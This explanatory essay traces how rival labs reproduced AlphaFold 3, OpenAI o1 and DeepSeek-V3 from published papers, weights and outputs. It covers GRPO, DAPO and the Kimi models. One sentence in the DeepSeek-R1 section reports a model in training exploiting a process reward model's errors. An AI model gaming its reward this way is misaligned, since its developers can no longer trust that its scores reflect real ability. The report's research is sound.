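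The OpenFold3 Team has a rival model and took most of the Protenix scores from ByteDance. But the team did run Protenix on the antibody test, so that result is the hardest to dismiss. ByteDance has since reported that its April version has a success rate on antibody complexes 9 to 13 percentage points higher than Protenix-v1's, which may have closed the gap.

The OpenFold3 Team got its AlphaFold 3 antibody predictions from an academic collaborator who had access to the weights. One benefit of the November release was that people building copies could measure how far behind they were. A company allowed to use the weights would have gained more, including, for at least a year, a better antibody model than any of the copies.

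### Why the paper was enough

The rebuilders could get nearly all the data for free. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment, and on public databases of sequences. Abramson and colleagues listed the databases with their versions and gave 30 September 2021 as the cut-off date for structures, which the Boltz-1 team also used. Few language model developers give outsiders anything comparable.

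DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 on structures predicted by earlier AlphaFold models as well as structures from archives, partly to stop it from predicting neat shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. DeepMind explained how to make such predictions, and rebuilders could follow the method because AlphaFold 2's weights were public. The OpenFold3 Team used those weights to predict two structures for each of about 13 million sequences, and kept the one with the higher confidence score. The Boltz-1 team avoided this work by using about 270,000 predicted structures that OpenFold had already published.

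The copies therefore benefited somewhat from released weights, but only those of AlphaFold 2. Even those weights were not strictly necessary, since OpenFold had already retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch and matched its accuracy. Ligo and ByteDance also reused parts of OpenFold's code.

The training run was cheap by the standards of language models. The OpenFold3 Team trained on 256 Nvidia H100 chips for 155,000 steps. It did not publish how long the run took, but at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the chips cost about $550,000 a month. A university with a few sponsors can raise that amount. At the same price, a month on 30,000 chips, within the range for a leading language model, costs about $65 million.

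The training data was mostly free and the training run was affordable, so Baidu and Chai Discovery needed only a few months to work out the details missing from the paper. They had comparable models before any AlphaFold 3 weights were available. GPT-3 also came with a detailed paper, but an open copy took about two years because its data was private and its training run was far more expensive.

A rival that has a good paper gains less from the weights when training is cheaper and more of the data is public. If training is very expensive or the data is secret, the rival can understand exactly how the model works and still be unable to build one like it.

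## OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1: a capability shown, then a method published

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, with striking test scores and almost no explanation of how it had trained the model. Rival labs had less to work from than the people who rebuilt AlphaFold 3, who had pseudocode. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 in mathematics, and published its weights and a report on its training. Several groups soon tried to follow the report, and their results show how much such a report can leave out.

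### What OpenAI showed and what it withheld

Most of OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports results. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high school mathematicians in the United States, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. That was with one attempt per problem. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI sampled 64 answers per problem and took the most common one, and to 93% when it sampled 1,000 and ranked them with a learned scoring function.

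Two charts plotted o1's accuracy on this exam against computing power, one for the computation used in reinforcement learning and the other for the computation used to think about each question. Accuracy rose smoothly in both, but the scale was logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. A rival could conclude that the method would keep improving results in larger runs, much as labs had concluded from the GPT-3 scaling curve.

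OpenAI published very little about how it trained o1. It said that it had used a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm to teach o1 to use its chain of thought (the written steps of its reasoning) well, and that the model had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. It did not describe the rewards, the training questions or the size of the model.

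Users could not read the reasoning either, only a summary that the model wrote. OpenAI's reasons included user experience, the wish to keep an unedited record it could monitor for signs of manipulation, and competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took the competitive reason to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals training models on o1's reasoning. The company published a few complete examples from o1-preview, the early version it opened to users that day. These gave readers a good idea of what the reasoning looked like but were far too few to train on.

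Outsiders tried to work out the rest. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark for AI reasoning, inferred that OpenAI had generated large numbers of artificial chains of thought for further training, but could not tell how the company selected them. Other researchers considered several competing explanations, some involving a search through many partial solutions. At least one group used the API to get long solutions from o1 and trained on those.

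### Four months to R1 and Kimi k1.5

DeepSeek showed its first reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, in November 2024, about two months after o1. Users could read its reasoning, as *Reasoning Revealed* reported, and the model beat o1-preview on the AIME. It was smaller than the later R1 and used a different base model, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

Moonshot AI moved just as fast. According to Longport, it introduced its mathematics model k0-math in November 2024 and its visual reasoning model k1 in December. It released Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, the same month DeepSeek released R1. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports that the model matched o1.

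| Date | Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 44.6% | service with hidden reasoning |
| September 2024 | o1 | 74.4% | scores only, at first |
| November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | 52.5% | service with visible reasoning |
| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | 77.5% | service and report |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | weights and report |

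By January OpenAI had a newer version of o1 that scored 79.2%, so R1 had caught up with it on this exam. DeepSeek later revised and expanded its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which also gives scores for the 2025 exam, whose questions came out after DeepSeek had trained the model. R1 solved 75% of them and o1 solved 80%. o1 also scored slightly higher on graduate-level science questions, with 75.7% to R1's 71.5%.

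### How much DeepSeek owed to o1

DeepSeek had the central algorithm for R1 before o1 appeared. *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) introduced this reinforcement learning method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO improved the mathematical performance of a small model, with 7 billion weights, that already did well on the benchmarks.

Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote publicly soon after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen knew how OpenAI had trained o1 and had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, so his remark deserves some weight. But it concerns only the method, and DeepSeek could have invented the method independently and still have put much more computing power into it because of o1.

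DeepSeek also tried two approaches that failed. In one, a process reward model scored each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether it was right, and the model in training learned to exploit the scorer's errors. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used to explore sequences of moves. Text can continue in far more ways than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search. If OpenAI had published its method, DeepSeek could presumably have skipped some of this work.

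Some people also suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the referees of the peer-reviewed version of its report, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that R1 could have learned from those models indirectly, because some of the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by them.

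Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the referees, could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI examples. But other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested to him that the training method was good enough without such examples.

The revised report includes an experiment on this question using Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1, so the model's training data could not have contained o1's reasoning. After DeepSeek trained it with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. On the 2025 exam the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a large improvement without any text from o1, although 22% is far below R1's 80%.

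DeepSeek's wording leaves it unclear whether it ran the experiment before o1 came out in September 2024 or only used a base model from before then. If it ran the experiment before o1's release, that would be good evidence that it was already pursuing this approach.

The timing suggests that it was. DeepSeek and Moonshot both had a reasoning model by November, and two months is very little time to design, train and launch one from nothing, so they had probably started earlier. Most likely, o1 helped by convincing them that the approach worked at scale and was worth a lot of computing power, which is close to what Cottier thought GPT-3 had done for Google and DeepMind. It also gave them something to aim at. DeepSeek tested R1 on the AIME, Codeforces programming contests and the science benchmark GPQA, all of which OpenAI had used to present o1. This evidence isn't good enough to estimate how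 many months they saved.

### What DeepSeek released with R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence. It also published an experimental version called R1-Zero and six smaller models made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's outputs. It provided code for running the models but not for training them. In the revised report, DeepSeek also promises the training data, but "xxx" appears where the web address should be.

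DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a simple method. It started with V3-Base, the general base model behind its V3 chatbot, and gave the model questions whose answers a program could check, without showing it examples of good reasoning. For mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with the correct one, and for code it ran a set of tests. The model got one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers.

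Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer because it started checking its work and trying alternatives. Late in the run, the word "wait" suddenly became common in its reasoning.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples before applying reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them. A second round of reinforcement learning covered general helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* notes that Moonshot had also fine-tuned Kimi k1.5 on long chains of thought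 before reinforcement learning.

All this was cheap once the base model existed. DeepSeek puts the cost at $294,000, including $202,000 for R1-Zero, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Scientific American reports that the base model cost about $6 million. A rival could download V3-Base for free and attempt the rest on a small budget, though it would still have to get the training to work.

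### How GRPO works

GRPO improves a model by comparing several of its own answers to the same question. The current model writes a group of G answers, and a program gives each one a reward r, which in the simplest case is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates an advantage A for each answer, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

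A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model writes four answers, which end in 408, 398, 418 and 384. Only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Training then changes the weights to make the tokens in the first answer more likely and those in the other three less likely.

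The algorithm raises the probability of everything in a correct answer, including any pointless remarks, because it has no information about which lines of the working were good. Over many thousands of questions, though, habits that tend to lead to correct answers get more positive advantages than negative ones, so they become more common.

If three of the four answers had been correct, the wrong one would have got −1.73 and the others 0.58 each. If all four had been correct or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

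An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward an answer will earn. That network is often about as large as the model itself, so GRPO saves a lot of memory and computation by using the group's mean reward instead.

The full quantity that GRPO tries to make as large as possible, averaged over the questions, is:

(1/G) × Σ [ min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D ]

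The sum runs over the G answers. The ratio ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, increasing a good answer's probability by more than 20% in one round does not raise the objective any further, which prevents sudden large changes. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for this. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 32 questions per step, 16 answers per question and a β of only 0.001.

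### From a published recipe to a working one

R1's weights were public, but Hugging Face still had to start a project to reconstruct how DeepSeek had trained the model. Tunstall told Fortune (2025) he hoped that several groups working together in the open could "decipher the secrets of R1".

Two months after R1, researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published *DAPO* (2025), which showed that the basic recipe alone could fall well short of DeepSeek's results. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning on the same model. With plain GRPO, the DAPO team's model scored only 30%. The team then developed four techniques that raised the score to 50%, using half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

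| Training method on Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Also ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Also raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Also penalise very long answers gradually | 41% |
| Also give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Also use only questions with mixed results (full DAPO) | 50% |
| DeepSeek's own run | 47% |

The largest single gain came from fixing a problem visible in the worked example. As the model improved, it got more questions right in all 16 attempts, and it learned nothing from those questions. The DAPO team discarded them, along with questions the model always got wrong, and kept sampling until each batch contained only questions with mixed results.

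The program also marked any answer that ran past the maximum length as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. The team first left such answers out of the training and later replaced the sudden penalty with one that grew as an answer went from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens. These two changes, which *DAPO* counts as one technique, added nine points in total.

The clipping limit favoured tokens that the model already preferred. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% could rise only to 1.2% in one round, while the limit for a token at 90% was 108%, which no probability can reach. Unlikely tokens therefore gained probability slowly, and the model's answers soon became nearly identical. The team raised ε to 0.28 for the upper limit and left it at 0.2 for the lower one.

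In the remaining change, the team gave all tokens the same weight. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. Equal weighting added just one point but made training more stable.

The difference between 30% and 47% is only a rough measure of what DeepSeek left out. The DAPO team used about 17,000 mathematics questions of its own, whereas DeepSeek also trained on code and science and allowed longer answers, up to 32,768 tokens. Some of the gap may come from these differences. The four techniques were also the DAPO team's own solutions, and DeepSeek may have solved the same problems in other ways.

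The revised R1 report gives the clipping limit ε for R1's first round of reinforcement learning as 10, which is 50 times the usual 0.2. DeepSeek calls the setting crucial because a lower value discards what the model could have learned from many of the tokens. The DAPO team also found the usual limit too tight, but loosened it only slightly, whereas DeepSeek almost removed it. The DAPO team had started from the usual value and found the problem by experiment. If the first version of the R1 report had included DeepSeek's value, it could have saved them some of that work.

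The revision also gave the training cost for the first time and described the data more fully. The reinforcement learning questions included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. Another lab could use these figures to plan a similar collection, but it would still have to find or write the questions.

By then the field had other working recipes. The DAPO team published its method, training code and questions, so from March 2025 a lab could start from a complete system that reached 50%. The team worked for ByteDance, a competitor of DeepSeek, and had in effect supplied the details missing from DeepSeek's report. It needed that report, the score of 47% as a target, and a base model from Alibaba, but it did not use R1's weights.

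### Training on R1's answers instead

A lab that wanted a good 32-billion-weight model could fine-tune an existing one on reasoning examples, which was easier than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested both methods on Qwen2.5-32B. In one experiment, it ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the model scored the 47% that the DAPO team later used as its target. In the other, it fine-tuned the same base model, without reinforcement learning, on the 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1, most of which contained R1-style reasoning.

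| Test | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on R1's data |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning scored higher on every test, by almost 26 points on the AIME. Even with the improved DAPO recipe, a lab would still have been more than 22 points behind. For a model of this size, training on R1's outputs was much more useful than copying its reinforcement learning method.

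However, DeepSeek concluded that progress beyond the current frontier may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A lab hoping to overtake R1 therefore had more use for the method than for R1's outputs, which better suited a lab that wanted a capable small model quickly.

Rivals could have collected examples of R1's reasoning without the weights, because DeepSeek let users of its service read it. But a lab with its own copy of R1 could more easily generate as much text as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, which contain about 4.3 billion tokens. It could also choose its own questions and discard every wrong answer. Rivals could not download o1 or read its original reasoning, and the summaries OpenAI showed were a poor substitute.

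### How much came from the base model

Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the researcher Kambhampati explains that DeepSeek needed a base model whose guesses were already decent. If the correct answer is among the model's top 15 guesses, training can move it to first place. If the model never produces the correct answer, every answer in each group is wrong and has an advantage of zero.

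Early on, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights. Yet it later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, which is as small as the smaller of the two models that failed. One possible explanation is that Alibaba had trained that model specifically for mathematics, so its guesses were right more often than its size would suggest.

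Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that models such as Qwen2.5-Math could become substantially more accurate even when the rewards were random or wrong, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards, modelled on theirs. The random reward is a coin toss. The inverted reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones. The third rewards the model for repeating a wrong answer that it often gives.

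If coin tosses give four answers the rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1, whether or not any of the answers is correct. The rewards contain no information about mathematics, so any improvement in mathematics must come from something already in the model.

Researchers disagree about what that is. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that the training switches the model from reasoning to recalling answers it memorised earlier. In its tests, the paper counts a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

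*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different account, in which training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's choices are. Its researchers trained the model on questions they believe Alibaba had not used for Qwen2.5-Math, so memorising those questions is unlikely to explain their results. On either account, the base model had abilities or knowledge that ordinary tests did not reveal, and almost any further training of this kind could bring out some of it.

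The DAPO team used Qwen2.5-32B, a different model from the same family, so some of its gain may have a similar origin. The base model can't explain the whole result, because plain GRPO and the full DAPO method started from the same weights and ended up 20 points apart. But the jump from almost 0% to 50% probably overstates what the method would do for a lab with a weaker base model. Such a lab would have to try the recipe on its own model to learn how much it helps.

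## DeepSeek-V3: a published design in other labs' models

DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which it had released a month earlier, in December 2024, with weights and a long technical report. Within a year, labs in China, France and Russia released models with nearly the same architecture as V3. Each lab trained its own weights, so it paid for a full training run. Outsiders can easily mistake a reused architecture for reused weights, as happened with the Chinese model Yi-34B.

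### Yi-34B and Llama

The startup 01.AI, founded by Kai-Fu Lee, released Yi-34B in November 2023. A developer on Hugging Face noticed that the model had exactly the same structure as Meta's Llama, except for two renamed tensors, and asked the company to restore Llama's names. According to TechNode, 01.AI agreed and said it had changed the names for experiments during training and not changed them back before release.

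In February 2024 the New York Times described 01.AI as having built on Meta's technology by "training its system with new data". A reader would probably take this to mean that 01.AI had downloaded Llama and trained it further. EleutherAI replied that the newspaper had misread a discussion on Hugging Face, which was about making Yi-34B work with software written for Llama. 01.AI said it had used none of Llama's weights and had trained its own on 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text.

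EleutherAI also traced the features that set Llama 2 apart from the original 2017 transformer, and Meta had invented none of them. Google researchers had published the activation function and the way attention heads share keys and values. The method for tracking word order came from a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology. Meta kept its training data and code private, and EleutherAI considers the data the main reason language models differ.

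EleutherAI was right about the weights, because the complaint concerned names and layout, which don't show that the numbers inside the tensors came from Meta. But 01.AI's promise to change the names "back" suggests that its engineers had started from Llama's layout or code, and the company credited Llama with reducing the work of building a model from scratch. Software for Llama looks up each tensor by name, so it works immediately with any model that has the same layout and names. EleutherAI acknowledged that departing from Llama's conventions had become a disadvantage.

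### How DeepSeek-V3 works

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights in 61 layers and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains the design in enough detail to rebuild it.

One of its main features is a compressed form of attention. In ordinary attention, each of many parallel "heads" turns every token into a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and then averages their values, giving more weight to the better matches. The software keeps all the earlier keys and values in memory, which takes a lot of space when the text is long. V3 uses multi-head latent attention, or MLA, to store less:

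c = W_down × h

k = W_key × c

v = W_value × c

Here h is the list of 7,168 numbers that represents a token inside the network, and c is a compressed version with 512 numbers. The model stores c, from which it can recover the keys k and values v for all 128 heads. It also stores 64 numbers that record the token's position.

Ordinary attention with 128 heads of 128 numbers each would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer, counting both keys and values, while V3 stores 576. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, V3 needs about 9 gigabytes across all layers instead of about 510.

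V3 also has an unusually large number of small experts. Each layer after the first three has 256, plus a shared expert that processes every token. The router picks eight of the 256 for each token. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or about 44 million weights, so the 256 experts in each of the 58 layers together hold about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion weights.

DeepSeek could have used 64 experts, each four times as wide, and had the router pick two, with the same number of weights and the same computation per token. But there are only 2,016 ways to pick two experts out of 64, compared with about 400 trillion ways to pick eight out of 256, as V3 does. V3 limits how many machines a token can go to, which rules out some of these combinations, but it can still combine its experts in far more ways than the 64-expert design could.

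Such a model needs to spread its tokens fairly evenly across its experts, because otherwise the chips that hold the little-used experts sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. V3 instead gives each expert i an adjustable bias b_i. The router gives each expert a score s_i between 0 and 1, and picks the eight experts with the highest s_i + b_i. After each training step, the algorithm lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones by the same amount.

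Suppose only one of the eight places is left for a token, and an overloaded expert scores 0.62 while an underused one scores 0.60. If both biases start at zero, after 11 steps the totals are 0.609 and 0.611, so the token goes to the underused expert. The bias affects only this choice, and the expert's share of the layer's output still depends on its original score of 0.60. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

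V3 learns more from each position in its training text because it predicts the next two tokens instead of only one. An extra module predicts the second token, and DeepSeek added that module's error to the training loss with a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion. After training, users can discard the module or speed up generation by having it draft tokens for the main model to check.

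DeepSeek did most of the multiplication during training with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as using 16-bit numbers. Eight bits cover only a small range, so one very large value can reduce the precision of the others that share its scale. To limit this, DeepSeek gave each group of 128 intermediate results and each 128-by-128 block of weights its own scale.

DeepSeek also found that its Nvidia H800 chips added up the products too imprecisely, with errors of up to nearly 2% in one test. It solved this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products, and it kept attention and the router at higher precision throughout. In trials with two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

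| Feature | Visible in the weights and configuration | Explained only in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | the matrices and the compressed sizes | little that a rival needs |
| Small experts | their number and width, and how many the router picks | how DeepSeek spread them over its chips |
| Adjustable biases | the final value of each bias | the update rule and the step of 0.001 |
| Predicting two tokens | the extra module | how much its error counted in training |
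| 8-bit training | the 8-bit weights and their scales | which calculations need more precision, and how to add up the products |

Nearly everything in the middle column is in the report too. If DeepSeek had kept the weights private, a rival could still have built the same architecture. It would mainly have lost the chance to check DeepSeek's performance claims by testing the model.

DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. A lab that copies the design can skip some of that work.

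### Labs that reused the design

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, with about 1.5 times as many weights as V3. Two more models with a similar design followed at the end of the year: GigaChat 3 Ultra from Sber, Russia's largest bank, and Mistral Large 3 from the French company Mistral AI. Both companies trained their models from scratch.

| Model | Total weights | Active per token | Compared with DeepSeek-V3 |
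|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 384 experts, 64 attention heads instead of 128 |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra (November 2025) | 702 billion | 36 billion | also has latent attention and multi-token prediction |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 675 billion | 41 billion | half as many experts, each twice as wide; accepts images |

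Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2* (2025), compares K2 with V3. Both models have 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and experts with a width of 2,048, and both send each token to eight experts plus one shared expert.

### Why Moonshot kept it

Shaowei Liu, a Moonshot engineer who worked on running the model efficiently, explained the decision in a post on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Before training K2, Moonshot ran many small experiments with other architectures, and the best of them only matched V3's. Moonshot was already taking two risks, a new optimiser and a larger model, and did not want to add a third by choosing a design that nobody had tested at that scale.

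Moonshot still ran its own experiments to search for an architecture. DeepSeek-V3 gave it a strong design to compare its ideas with, and evidence that small experiments could not have provided: the design still worked with hundreds of billions of weights.

The company also decided that K2 should cost no more to train and run than V3, whose costs were about as much as the company could afford. It made four changes within that limit.

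K2's biggest change was the increase from 256 experts to 384. In Moonshot's small-scale tests, adding experts lowered the loss even when the number active per token stayed the same. A model with V3's ratio of 32 experts for each active one needed 15% more computation to reach the same loss than a model with K2's ratio of 48.

More experts meant more weights to read from memory while generating text. If Moonshot spread the model over 128 chips, each chip would have to read about 10 gigabytes of expert weights instead of 7.5. Moonshot made up for this by halving the number of attention heads, which Liu estimated would save about 5 gigabytes per chip. In Moonshot's tests, doubling the heads had lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but it would have increased the computation needed to run K2 on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%.

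The other two changes were smaller. K2 uses experts in every layer except the first, whereas V3 uses them only after the third. Moonshot also removed a rule that divided the experts into groups and restricted which ones a token could use.

K2's training schedule also looks much like V3's. Both labs held the learning rate constant for 10 trillion tokens, at 0.00022 for DeepSeek and 0.0002 for Moonshot, and then lowered it tenfold along a cosine curve. DeepSeek finished at 0.0000073 and Moonshot at 0.000007. DeepSeek's batches were about 63 million tokens and Moonshot's about 67 million. Moonshot credits the general shape of the schedule to an earlier paper, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence. If Moonshot copied the numbers, it must have got them from DeepSeek's report, because nobody could have read them from the weights.

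Moonshot rejected some of DeepSeek's other methods. It did not use DualPipe, a training schedule DeepSeek invented in which chips exchange data while they calculate. DualPipe requires two copies of the weights, which Moonshot found would take too much memory for a model with over a trillion weights. Moonshot also did not calculate with 8-bit numbers, because preliminary tests suggested that doing so might make the model worse, but it did store some intermediate results as 8-bit numbers.

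Meta was also studying DeepSeek's work. On an earnings call in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that DeepSeek had done several new things and that Meta hoped to implement some of its advances (transcript in Fortune, 2025). He also said he expected the rest of the field to learn something from every new company's launch. But he did not name any particular advance, and R1 had come out that month, so he may not have had V3's architecture in mind. His remark is evidence that Meta planned to learn from DeepSeek, but little evidence of how much it eventually used.

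### A problem the design did not solve

K2's new optimiser was Muon. In Moonshot's earlier tests with equal data and computation, models trained with Muon did substantially better than models trained with AdamW, the standard optimiser, which DeepSeek had used for V3. However, Muon made training unstable on larger models.

The problem was in the attention scores, which measure how well a query matches a key. The model turns these scores into shares of attention with an exponential function, so a token whose score is 10 points higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much attention. When Moonshot trained a test model with 53 billion weights, the highest scores quickly passed 1,000. At that level, the training loss often jumps and the run sometimes fails completely. In a talk reported in *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲* (Li, 2026), Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, described the same problem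 in scaling Muon up to K2.

DeepSeek, which trained with AdamW, had not faced this problem. Many labs prevent it by rescaling all queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them. Moonshot could not do so because it had adopted DeepSeek's latent attention, which saves memory by not building the full keys when the model runs, so there are no full keys to rescale.

Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each training step, it checks the highest score S in each attention head. If S is above 100, it calculates

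γ = 100 / S

and multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √γ. Suppose the highest score in a head is 400. Then γ is 0.25 and √γ is 0.5, so the algorithm halves both sets of weights. The same query and key would now give a score of 100, because the score is a product of the two. All heads share the part of the key that records position, so the algorithm leaves that part alone and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ.

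Only a few heads had very high scores, and QK-Clip left the others unchanged. In the full run, the highest score rose to 100 early on, stayed there until about 30% of the way through, and then fell by itself. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss.

DeepSeek had also trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens without any serious loss spikes. This was good evidence that the architecture trained stably with AdamW, but that stability did not carry over to a different optimiser. Moonshot had to find and solve this problem itself, and then published the solution for others, including DeepSeek.

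### Ready-made software

A lab that releases or sells a model also needs software to run it on many chips at once, which is difficult to build for a model with hundreds of experts. DeepSeek's report describes the setup it used for V3. DeepSeek generated text on groups of 320 chips. In each group, 256 chips held one expert each, and the other 64 held the shared expert and spare copies of the busiest experts. DeepSeek periodically changed which experts it copied as demand shifted.

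Moonshot adopted the same general scheme for K2. Liu noted that the two models' configuration files differed in only four places, one for each of Moonshot's changes. A program that can run V3 therefore needs little change beyond the new configuration values to run K2.

The weights matter more here than they do for the architecture. Outside programmers have little reason to write and tune software for a model they cannot download. The release of V3's weights gave them one, and any lab that later used the same layout could benefit from their work. Zuckerberg hoped for a similar effect with Llama. He said in the same earnings call that if more people used Llama, chip makers and software developers would optimise their products for it, and Meta would benefit from some of the improvements.

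A model with an unfamiliar design needs new software to run it. Moonshot launched its next large model, Kimi K3, on its own service in July 2026 but held back the weights for about a week and a half. In its launch announcement, Kimi (2026) said it was working with hosting companies and open-source software maintainers to settle technical details. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a post from a project that makes free software for running language models, describes the new memory management and other methods the model needed.

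### Kimi K3 and the exchange in 2026

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active per token. Its design is much further from V3's. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's own method. These layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing store of keys and values, so their computation per token does not increase as the text gets longer. The other 24 still use a version of DeepSeek's latent attention. Connections that Moonshot calls attention residuals also let later layers use the results of much earlier ones directly.

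Each layer after the first has 896 experts, and the router picks 16 of them for each token. The experts use a design called LatentMoE, which compresses the data they process, much as latent attention compresses keys and values. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka, describes it as essentially the same as the LatentMoE in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Moonshot calls its version Stable LatentMoE, and given the shared name, the two companies probably didn't invent it separately.

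K3 also builds on V3's method of balancing the experts, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on Moonshot's report. V3 changes each bias by a fixed 0.001 per step, so it responds slowly when demand for an expert changes suddenly. K3 calculates each expert's bias directly from the scores that all the tokens give it. With 16 of 896 experts active for each token, each expert should get about 1.8% of the tokens, so the algorithm can set each bias to give the expert roughly that share.

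Moonshot says in *Kimi K3* (2026) that K3 uses computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. This figure combines gains from the new architecture, training and data, so it does not show how much Moonshot gained from LatentMoE or any other single change.

Moonshot borrowed from DeepSeek again after K3. K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, replaced the latent attention in those 24 layers with a newer DeepSeek design, DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In that design, a small component selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens, and the model attends only to those. Raschka also found Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention in a competitor's model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash, alongside parts that came from DeepSeek.

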